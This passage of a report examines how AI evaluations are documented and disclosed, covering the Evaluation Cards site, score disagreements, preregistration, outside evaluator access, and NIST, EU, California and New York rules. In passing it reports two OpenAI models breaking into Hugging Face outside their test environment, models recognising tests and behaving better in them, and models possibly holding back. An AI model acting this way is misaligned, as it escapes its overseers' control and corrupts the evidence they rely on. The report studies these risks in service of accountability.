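For example, a reader might see the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH. The score's full path is the MATH family, Artificial Analysis, MATH-500, the advanced mathematics split, and accuracy. Another site's "MATH" score may come from a different set of problems, and comparing their paths would show this.

The site also attaches four signals to the results.

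| Signal | Question | How the site answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone else rerun the test? | Flags a result that lacks the temperature or token limit, or, for agents, the harness, evaluation plan or evaluation limits |
| Completeness | How much documentation does the benchmark have? | Averages how fully 28 fields are filled in |
| Provenance | Who reported the score? | Labels it first-party, third-party or collaborative, and lists risks linked to the benchmark |
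| Comparability | Do the reported scores agree? | Flags scores for the same model, benchmark and metric that differ by more than 5% of the metric's range |

The comparability threshold is 5 points on a metric that runs from 0 to 100%. The site applies it to scores from different setups within one organisation and to scores from different organisations. The site gives no grades and leaves missing values blank instead of estimating them. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, although the score measures only documentation.

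### Reading GPT-5's page

A reader can start with the share of results documented well enough to rerun. On 4 June 2026, GPT-5's page had 213 results on 118 benchmarks from 19 organisations, but only 11 of those results (5%) had both a temperature and a token limit. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* quickstart guide shows a badge of 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, or 14 of 39 results. That percentage is about seven times higher mainly because Claude Opus 4.7 has far fewer results in total, as the two models have similar numbers of documented results.

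An evaluation report may leave out the temperature because the evaluator couldn't set it. GPT-5, like some other reasoning models, doesn't let users change this setting.

The next part of the page groups the benchmarks by subject. A reader should look for the subjects that matter for the intended use and treat a blank as a missing result rather than a low score. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* points out that a missing safety result is not evidence of safety.

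Below that, a chart shows who reported the results. GPT-5 had 27 first-party results (13%) and 186 third-party results (87%). The breakdown by subject is more useful than the total, because 186 outside results don't help a reader whose subject has none. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the page had only OpenAI's own results. Epoch AI runs that benchmark itself, so it's worth checking its website before concluding that no outside result exists.

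The last part lists the scores. By default, it shows one score per benchmark, using the median if several were reported. If only two were reported, the median is halfway between them and may be a score that nobody obtained. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Evaluation Researchers* explains how to switch to a more detailed view, which shows the range of scores and lets the reader open each one to see its source and settings.

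Three organisations reported GPT-5's score on MATH-500, and their results ranged from 84.7% (LLM Stats) to 98.9% (Artificial Analysis). A reader should compare the settings and use the score whose setup best matches the intended use. If the settings are blank, the whole range is a fairer summary than the median. Anyone who quotes a figure should include the snapshot date at the top of the page, because the numbers change as the collection grows.

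### Gaps and disagreements in the collection

Reuel and colleagues counted 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of these, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one basic setup field. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every agent benchmark result lacked both the evaluation plan and the limits.

The collection had both first-party and third-party results for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, the third-party records had 16.6% of the basic fields filled in, and the first-party records had 0.0%. Developers may disclose less than outside testers, but contributors could also have copied scores from launch tables and left out settings that appear only in system cards, such as Anthropic's Terminal-Bench settings. A blank field is therefore a reason to search the developer's documents, not proof that the developer withheld the setting.

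The median benchmark had a completeness score of 10.7%, or 3 of the 28 fields. This score is a limited measure of how well benchmarks are documented, because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description from Auto-BenchmarkCards. The median benchmark is almost certainly one without a description. On GPT-5's page, the 64 benchmarks with a description scored 93%, while the others scored 11%. Some of the low-scoring benchmarks may have thorough papers that Auto-BenchmarkCards hasn't processed.

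Of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party, usually someone other than the developer. On MMLU-Pro, for instance, 383 of 401 models had only third-party results, 6 had only developer results, and 12 had both. The developer was the only source for 15.1% of agent benchmark results but 0.8% of safety benchmark results. The lack of outside checks on agents matters because the choice of harness can change their scores so much.

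In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had scored the same model on the same metric (51.9%), the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. Reuel and colleagues also report a flagged difference in only 7.2% of the roughly 900 model and benchmark pairs with several reporting parties. Most of those pairs probably had no metric that two organisations had both scored, so the site couldn't have flagged them. The 51.9% is the better guide to how often scores disagree when a direct comparison is possible. It may not apply to the many results with a single reporter, since people may be more likely to retest a model whose published score looks odd.

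The threshold also doesn't account for sampling error. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a difference of two correct answers is 6.7 points and triggers a flag. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, two single runs will typically differ by √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2/30), or about 10 points, by chance. MMLU-Pro has more than 12,000 questions, so a 3-point difference there is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the site wouldn't flag it. Some of the 94 disagreements may therefore be noise, and some of the other 87 groups may contain real differences.

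Mistakes in matching names create further false disagreements, because the scores of two different tests can seem to conflict if the software merges them. The software can also miss a real conflict by treating one test as two. In random samples of 200 names of each type, it was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and only 77.4% of benchmarks. In one flagged case, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

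The collection also contains only what contributors and automatic tools have added, and it overrepresents English-language benchmarks and leading models. Reuel and colleagues argue that these gaps come from the public record and would appear on any site that used the same sources. That is reasonable, but those sources cover only part of the public record.

A later version of the home page, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, covers 134,652 combinations. It reports that 78% of them lack at least one setup item and that the rate of disagreement between parties is 21%. The list of setup items now includes the reasoning budget and the number of attempts, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*. The lower percentages may come from new records or new definitions, so they aren't evidence that developers have become more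 open.

### Why Epoch AI found close agreement

Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond with scores from its own runs. It chose the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. The models were all released between 2023 and 2025.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
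| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is probably rare. Seven of the published scores came from the developers. Mistral hadn't reported one, so Epoch AI used a third party's score that Mistral had endorsed.

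The comparison is better at ruling out large exaggerations than small ones. Epoch AI's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so a published score had to differ from Epoch AI's by about 4 to 6 points for the difference to be significant. Six of the seven self-reported scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. That average has an error of about 1 point, so the data are compatible with an average exaggeration of anywhere from zero to 3 points.

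All eight differences are below the 5-point threshold that half of the 181 groups in Evaluation Cards exceeded. One reason is that GPQA Diamond has multiple-choice questions and needs no tools, which leaves testers fewer ways to run it differently. The 181 groups cover a range of benchmarks, and some may include matching errors.

Epoch AI checked developers' scores against those of one careful tester, while Evaluation Cards can flag a disagreement between any two organisations, including two third parties. A flag doesn't show which organisation is wrong, or that a developer exaggerated. A reader can therefore consistently trust a leading developer's GPQA score and still avoid ranking models with scores from several organisations.

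### What other formats record

Researchers have proposed several other ways to document evaluations, with names that are easy to confuse. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the database that supplies the scores in Evaluation Cards. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of all the evaluations of one model. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues at Meta, 2025) introduces a questionnaire about how an evaluation works. *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard way to describe a benchmark.

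| Format | Each record covers | What a reader can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | One evaluation run | Who ran it, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and what the score means |
| EvalCards | One model | Which abilities, languages and safety risks the evaluations covered, and whether outsiders assessed it |
| Eval Factsheets | One evaluation method | Who made it, what it measures, where its data come from, how grading works and how reliable it is |
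| BenchmarkCards | One benchmark | Its aims, methods, data sources and limitations |

Every Eval Ever is the most useful format for explaining why two scores differ. LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, has published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 because the testers used different harnesses. The database keeps both scores and records why they differ. It can also store the model's answer to each question, so researchers can check the grading or recalculate a score without paying for a new run. Software automatically converts the output of three common testing programs, and contributors can submit incomplete records. This makes the database easier to fill, but it also leaves many settings blank.

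EvalCards makes gaps in a model's evaluation coverage easy to see. Dhar and colleagues filled in a card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The card lists 63 languages and 11 results for abilities such as mathematics and coding, but its sections for safety tests and third-party risk assessments are empty. Someone who read only the scores could easily miss these gaps.

Eval Factsheets has 27 questions and also covers methods without a fixed answer key, such as using one language model to judge another. A company that wants to know whether a benchmark suits its work should start with a factsheet or benchmark card, but it needs the record of the run to check a particular score.

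### Committing to a plan in advance

All these formats describe an evaluation after it has happened. With preregistration, an evaluator files a dated plan before seeing any results. The plan lists the tests, the setup, the scoring rules and the results that would support or contradict each conclusion.

Suppose a developer compares its model with an equally good one on a single test chosen in advance. There is a 2.5% chance that the developer's model will have a statistically significant lead through luck. If the developer runs ten independent tests and reports only the best result, the chance rises to 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. Disclosing every setting of the reported test does not lower that chance. If a public plan lists all ten tests, readers can see that nine results are missing and ask for them.

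Preregistration also limits convenient changes during testing. After a disappointing run, a developer can usually find a sensible reason to raise the token limit, change the grader or remove faulty tasks. Each decision might be right, but the developer is more likely to look for problems when the score is low. A plan can include a rule such as "we will exclude any task whose reference solution fails", which applies whatever the model scores. For tests of dangerous skills, the developer can decide beforehand what score would be worrying, and the STREAM checklist includes an item on whether it did.

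Readers can trust a test plan only if they can trust its date. A developer could run the tests privately and then register the ones that went well, or register several plans and mention only one. If an outside body dated every plan and eventually published them all, developers couldn't hide the extra plans, and it would be harder to register a plan after testing. The body could keep the plan for a dangerous test sealed. Developers may need to change a plan when software fails or a benchmark turns out to have errors, but they should list each change and the reason for it.

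Preregistration is still very rare for AI evaluations. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to a registered plan, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks, partly because the field is new and few people have had a reason to fill it in. Reuel and colleagues plan to link the site to PREP-Eval, a proposed registration protocol, once the protocol is running.

### Blind tests

Registering a plan doesn't prevent test questions from appearing in a model's training data. If a developer discloses that some did, readers know that the score may be too high, but they can't work out what the model would have scored otherwise.

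In July 2026, NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that keeps its test data secret. NIST (2026) invites organisations to provide a meaningful task and an original dataset that others can't access. Developers submit models, and NIST tests them all in a closed environment, using the same data and scoring. It publishes each model's name and scores with a measure of uncertainty. Data providers learn how leading models handle their task without running the evaluation themselves.

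The programme is at an early stage. It began with three tests and results from one model. The tests involve quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos, so they are of little use to someone choosing a model for legal work. NIST plans to expand the programme in four phases and eventually run hundreds of tests.

Participation is voluntary, so a model's absence from the leaderboard isn't evidence that it would do badly. NIST adds on its *FAQs* page that results on the current tests shouldn't be expected to match performance on new data and tasks, and that they aren't endorsements. Keeping the test data secret can't make a poor test relevant or stop a developer from submitting many versions of a model and advertising the best one.

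### What outside evaluators need

Anyone with a customer account can rerun many benchmarks, but some questions require more help from the developer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators often get limited model access, information and time. They add that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

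The kind of access determines which claims an evaluator can check.

| Access | What an evaluator can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Customer account | Rerun benchmarks and look for failures | Whether good behaviour comes from the model or from filters around it |
| Version with fewer safeguards | Measure dangerous skills with fewer refusals | Whether the model is holding back |
| Weights and internal activity | Look for signs that the model recognises a test, or train it further to bring out hidden abilities | How the developer trained the model and plans to deploy it |
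| Internal documents and staff | Check for contamination and confirm which version customers will get | Anything the developer leaves out |

Apollo Research (2026), a company that evaluates AI models, argues that evaluators need deeper access because models can recognise tests and behave better in them. Evaluators with only a customer account can't suppress a model's awareness of a test to see how its behaviour changes. Apollo Research has a professional interest in getting more access, but that doesn't affect whether its argument is sound.

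Evaluators without an agreement face the more basic problem that a company can restrict the accounts they rely on, as Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* notes in its review of seven AI companies' policies. Companies also block certain requests, and an automated filter may be unable to distinguish a criminal from a researcher testing whether a model will help with a crime. Evaluators therefore need a way to identify themselves and assurance that they won't lose their accounts for good-faith testing.

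Developers have reasons to be careful too, since someone could steal their valuable weights and internal documents. Evaluators risk losing the secrecy of their test questions, because a developer could store any questions sent to its servers and train on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that an arrangement has to protect both sides. For example, a neutral party could hold the model and the questions and release only the results.

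By September 2026, key AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). How useful such a commitment is depends on what the evaluators can examine and how long they have. For example, METR's review of Claude Opus 5.5 can't be used to check the model's alignment because it didn't cover alignment.

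## What documentation standards and laws ask for

A developer knows every test it ran and alone decides which of its own results to publish. Outside evaluators can examine only what it shows them. The developer earns more if the results it publishes make the model look good. Hospitals, employers and governments act on those results, and their decisions affect people who never use the model. For these reasons, standards bodies and lawmakers don't leave evaluation coverage entirely to companies and their customers.

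Governments can be as poorly informed as customers. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside the test environment. According to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Yicai, 2026), Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the EU AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

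California's law, as described in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, lets companies design their own risk management because they have much of the technical expertise. It makes them disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check their claims. The evidence should also help lawmakers write later rules, since they could lock in rules that don't work by acting too early or leave the public exposed to serious risks by waiting. Contributors to the study have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives reports under the law, so it isn't an entirely outside view.

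An economist might object that buyers can get developers to disclose without any law. Suppose three developers run the same safety test and score 90, 60 and 30. If nobody publishes, a buyer who knows the usual range of scores expects the average, 60, from each. The first developer gains by publishing its 90. The buyer now expects an average of 45 from the other two, so the second developer gains by publishing its 60. The buyer can then infer that the developer that hasn't published scored 30.

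This argument works only if the buyer knows that all three ran the test. If the third developer might not have run it, the buyer can't tell whether there is a score to disclose, and the developer can withhold its score of 30. Readers of system cards usually don't know which tests were run, as with the tests that disappeared from Anthropic's September card. A rule requiring developers to name the tests they ran could therefore pressure them to publish the scores too.

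### What disclosure costs

NIST's draft standard on documentation, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (NIST AI 300-1; Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), describes the main drawbacks of documenting a model. Documentation takes money and staff time, can delay a release, and may reveal trade secrets or help people misuse the model. The draft notes that some of these effects can also be reversed. For example, writing documentation adds steps before a release but can speed up later releases because staff find information more easily.

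The drawbacks of disclosure depend heavily on what a developer discloses. Publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, but naming a public benchmark would not. Competitors might learn about a product in development from the name of a private test, though a developer could describe the test in general terms. Added length also burdens readers. System cards already run to tens of thousands of words, and a complete set of results would make them longer, while a list of test names would add a page or two.

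Compulsory disclosure could also discourage testing. A developer that has to publish every bad result can avoid publishing one by not running the test, and then even the developer doesn't learn about the problem. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by making some tests compulsory or by letting developers report sensitive results confidentially to a government office.

Many developers write no documentation when no rule requires it. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, counted 2,305,649 models on Hugging Face in December 2025, of which 753,881 (33%) had no documentation file. Many of these undocumented models are probably experiments that hardly anyone else uses. In a sample of 100 models, spread evenly over five popularity bands up to 100,000 downloads, only 8 had no documentation. They also compared 16 documented models and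 found no relation between the complexity of a model card's headings and the model's number of downloads. The sample is tiny, but it gives no sign that more elaborate cards attract more users.

### What NIST's draft asks for

NIST AI 300-1 is a "zero draft", a thorough proposal that NIST writes as a starting point for a standards body. It covers public documentation for datasets and any type of AI model. *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, says the draft's templates could help organisations that lack the resources to design their own.

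The draft has a basic template and a more detailed default profile. The basic template for models has eight fields. Only the first, which identifies the model, is required. The governance field is recommended, and the other six, including evaluation and intended use, are optional.

The default profile divides the eight fields into subfields and raises some of the expectations. For example, evaluation is recommended instead of optional. The table shows the parts about tests and limitations.

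| Field | Status in the default profile | What the developer would write |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Limitations | Recommended if the developer knows of a likely use for which the model is unsuitable | Technical constraints and known failures |
| 2.7 Out-of-scope use | Optional | Uses that the developer advises against |
| 6 Evaluation | Recommended | The aims, findings and limitations of the tests |
| 6.1 Methodology | Recommended | How the developer tested the model, and which methods were automated |
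| 6.1.1 Datasets | Recommended | A reference to documentation for each test dataset |
| 6.2 Third-party evaluation | Optional | Who tested the model, what they covered and what access they had |
| 6.3 Analyses | Optional | Overall performance and results for separate groups |
| 6.4 Performance limitations | Recommended if tests revealed limits that users might not expect | The results that show those limits |
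| 6.5 Metrics and results | Recommended | Scores, particularly on established benchmarks |
| 6.5.1 Intended use tested | Required if the developer reports results separately for several uses | The use that each group of results is about |
| 6.5.2 Robustness | Optional | Results under unfamiliar or hostile conditions |
| 6.5.3 Reliability of results | Optional | Confidence intervals and other signs of stability |
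| 6.6 Risks and impacts | Recommended if this model or a similar one has publicly documented harms | Known risks, including those that remain |

The draft gives certain words fixed meanings, following the conventions of international standards. "Shall" marks a requirement, and a developer has to meet every requirement to claim truthfully that it follows the standard. "Should" marks advice, which a developer can ignore and still truthfully make that claim. "May" gives permission, and "can" describes what is possible. The standard would be voluntary, so none of these words creates a legal duty.

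A developer could therefore conform to the default profile with a very short document that doesn't mention any tests. The document would have to identify and briefly describe the model, give its own version number and set out the licence terms, and in some cases include details such as the model's retirement date. A buyer who reads that a model card conforms to NIST AI 300-1 should still check which profile the developer followed and whether the card includes the evaluation field.

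The requirement for a version number is useful because developers revise their cards after publication, as OpenAI did with the one for GPT-6 Astra.

NIST recommends a statement in field 6.4 if tests "have revealed" a limit, so the field doesn't cover limits that nobody tested for. A developer that tested its model in Yoruba and got poor results should report them, but one that never tested in Yoruba has no such results to report. The general advice for field 6 partly fills this gap, since the "limitations" of the tests could include untested languages. But the draft has no subfield for them, so a developer could easily leave them out.

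Several of the optional fields are important to readers. Reporting results for separate groups was the main purpose of the original 2018 model card, but it is optional here. Confidence intervals are also optional, although a different NIST publication, by Keller and colleagues, shows how easily evaluators misjudge them. The optional field on third-party evaluation is well designed because, if developers filled it in, readers could see which subjects an outside review had left out.

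There is no evaluation field for listing tests that the developer ran but whose results it didn't report. A developer could fill in every field truthfully by describing its three best benchmarks in detail and leaving out thirty others.

Anyone can write a stricter profile for a particular purpose. A profile can make optional fields required and add new ones, but it can't relax the basic template. For example, a group of hospitals could write one that required results for medical records, a list of every medical test the developer had run, and a reason for each missing score. A certification scheme could also make the recommended fields compulsory. Developers would have to agree to follow the profile, which they are more likely to do if large customers insist on it.

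### Models, systems and the earlier outline

NIST's draft defines a model as only its architecture and learned parameters, so the filters that block harmful requests are outside its scope. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 would therefore count as the same model, even though their different safeguards led to different scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Amironesei and Dunietz say they found no principled way to include some of the surrounding software without having to document the whole system, and they judge that practice for whole systems is less mature.

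The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil society group, had criticised this limit in an earlier outline of the draft. It argued that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, and pointed to several published frameworks for documenting whole systems. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* summarises the Center's comments. Comparing them with the July draft shows that NIST adopted some of what the Center asked for.

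| The Center's request | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge documentation of whole systems as future work | Done, though whole systems remain out of scope |
| Distinguish datasets for pretraining, fine-tuning and evaluation | Done, with fields for the stage at which the developer used each dataset |
| Clarify whether robustness means resistance to attack or stable performance | Done; the field covers both |
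| Give governance a fuller place | Done in part; it is now a recommended field with subfields |
| Disclose overlap between training and test data | No evaluation field asks for this |

The last request is directly relevant to contamination. A developer could mention overlap between training and test data under the limitations of its tests, but a separate field would show whether it had checked. Anthropic's note that it had not checked ArXivMath for contamination is the kind of statement that would go in such a field.

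NIST accepted comments on the draft until 16 September 2026. After the next revision, which it describes as "possibly final", NIST plans to submit the text to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. If INCITS/AI adopts the proposal, it can submit the proposal to a joint subcommittee of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. Members from many countries would then have to reach consensus, so the designations could become stricter or looser before any standard appears.

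A companion draft will set out a general framework for testing AI, while NIST AI 800-2 covers how to run automated benchmarks.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act binds companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU, including companies based elsewhere. It adds further duties for models with systemic risk, which are powerful enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations.

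Article 53 of the EU AI Act (reproduced by Better Regulation) requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation on the model's "training and testing process and the results of its evaluation", and to give it to the European Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) notes that free open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

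Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the documentation, which for all models include the computing power used in training and the energy consumed (Prighter, *Annex XI*). For models with systemic risk, the provider must also describe its evaluation strategies in detail, with the results, criteria and metrics. This description has to include "the methodology on the identification of limitations", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. That could help an inspector more than a list of known flaws, because a full account of the method would show, for example, whether the provider looked for weaknesses only in English. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, so they can't avoid a bad result by not testing.

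The Act requires providers to publish very little of this. They must publish a summary of the content they used for training, but they don't have to publish their evaluation results.

Companies that build products on a model are entitled to separate documentation, which must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. The minimum contents in Annex XII of the *EU AI Act* include the intended tasks, the acceptable uses and the release date, but not test scores. A hospital that only uses discharge summary software built on a model would not be entitled to this documentation, so it should ask the firm that built the software for the relevant parts.

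The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its transparency chapter covers the documentation that all providers owe to authorities and to companies building on their models (European Commission, 2025). Signatories of its safety and security chapter, which deals with systemic risk, agree to publish summaries of their safety reports, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The code is separate from a newer one on labelling AI-generated content, which more than 180 organisations have signed, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

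The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and restrict access to the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

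The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has limited capacity to check the answers. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new enforcement powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A team of that size can't repeat every test for every large model, so it will depend heavily on providers' own documentation and on tips.

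Yicai describes three channels for tips: one for the public, one for companies that build on a model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. A company that receives inadequate documentation can complain through the second channel, and a former employee who knows about an unreported test could use the confidential one.

Separate rules for high-risk uses of AI will start later than planned. According to Xinhua, the new dates are December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

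### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm DLA Piper's briefing *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that it would be the broadest public transparency law in effect for US AI developers. An analysis by the California Assembly calls it "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed.

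The law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

Every covered developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially changes an old one. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists seven items:

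- the developer's website
- a way to contact the developer
- the release date
- the supported languages
- the types of output, such as text or images
- the intended uses
- general restrictions on use.

The list doesn't include test results or limitations, so a developer can name Yoruba as a supported language without saying how well the model works in it.

Large developers must also summarize in the report their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of third-party evaluators and any other steps they took under their safety framework. A system card can serve as the report, so readers will often find these summaries in a document the developer would have published anyway.

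SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. Large developers therefore have to summarise their work on biological weapons risk, but the law doesn't require any developer to report tests of coding, medical accuracy or bias.

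Each large developer also has to write and publish the framework that determines which assessments it will carry out. It can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to make few and vague commitments. It is harder to show that a developer broke a commitment to "appropriate testing" than a commitment to run ten named tests. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in these frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

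SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer ran five tests of whether its model helps people make biological weapons and reported only the one with a reassuring result, the state could argue that the selection was misleading, even though every number in the report was accurate. The developer would have a defence if it had acted reasonably and in good faith. The ban would not cover selectively reported coding benchmarks, because they are not statements about catastrophic risk.

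Developers may redact parts of a published report if the full text would reveal trade secrets, weaken their own security, endanger the public or the nation, or break the law. They have to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This rule covers only material removed from a report, so it doesn't require developers to justify never writing about a test.

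Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The public doesn't receive these summaries, which are exempt from public records requests.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest companies that count as large. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller company with a frontier model must still publish its report but faces no fine under this clause if it doesn't.

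### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and then replaced most of its text, so older descriptions of the act may be wrong. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, which relies on a law firm's summary. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amended text, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows SB 53. It has the same thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk and contents for the transparency report. The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that developers can also use a system card as the report, as under SB 53.

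The California and New York laws differ in wording and enforcement. California requires a framework to describe how a large developer "approaches" subjects such as risk thresholds and outside assessment. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them, which makes vague promises harder to defend. Repeat violations in New York can cost up to $3 million each. Developers there must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

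New York also requires large developers to register. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state opened the portal on 10 November and that companies have until 1 January to register. Late developers can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The registration form covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, but nothing about evaluations. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, which is still useful to readers.

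An office in New York's Department of Financial Services runs the register. The state's Attorney General can sue over missing reports and misleading statements, and announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The office may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it decides that they would improve safety and transparency. This power could matter more for evaluation coverage, because New York could use it to ask developers for more information about their tests without passing another law. However, a developer might challenge a rule that went beyond catastrophic risk. California's act has no equivalent clause.

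Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states and argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That pace is a good reason not to write a fixed set of benchmarks into law, since many would be saturated within a year. It is a weaker reason not to require developers to list the tests they ran, because the list would change as they chose different tests.

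### Whether any of them requires a full list of tests

None of the four texts explicitly requires a developer to list every test it ran.

| | NIST AI 300-1 | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status in December 2026** | Draft; comments closed | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| **Who is covered** | Anyone who chooses to follow it | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
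| **Evaluations** | Recommended in the default profile | Testing process and results; detailed strategies for systemic-risk models | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, from large developers | As in California |
| **Limitations** | Recommended under certain conditions | Method for finding them, for systemic-risk models; enough information for companies that build on a model | No general duty | No general duty |
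| **What the public sees** | The whole document | A summary of training content, but not the evaluation file | The report, with any redactions | The report, with any redactions |
| **Who enforces it** | Nobody | The AI Office | The Attorney General | The Attorney General; a state office for registration |
| **Maximum fine** | None | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
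| **Full list of tests** | No | No, but authorities can ask for information | No | No |

INCLUDE, a multilingual exam, is one of the tests missing from the contents list of Anthropic's September card. It has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so neither state law requires Anthropic to report it or explain its absence. If Anthropic did run it, the result would probably belong in the technical documentation that the AI Office can request. NIST's draft recommends reporting results in general but has no field for explaining why one is missing.

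CyScenarioBench is a harder case, because a cyberattack by a model without human oversight can count as a catastrophic risk. If Anthropic used the test in an assessment under its framework, California requires a summary of that assessment. But an assessment can combine a dozen tests, and the summary needn't name each one, so Anthropic could comply by stating only the conclusion that its cyber tests supported as a whole.

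The EU comes closest to requiring a full list of evaluation results, since a provider that left out bad ones could hardly claim to have described its evaluation in detail. A regulator can follow up on a suspicious gap, but customers and researchers have no right to see the documentation. In the American states, the public sees more about catastrophic risk but has no right to information about ordinary performance. The voluntary formats don't cover unreported tests either, since STREAM covers the details of tests in a report and Evaluation Cards collects published results.

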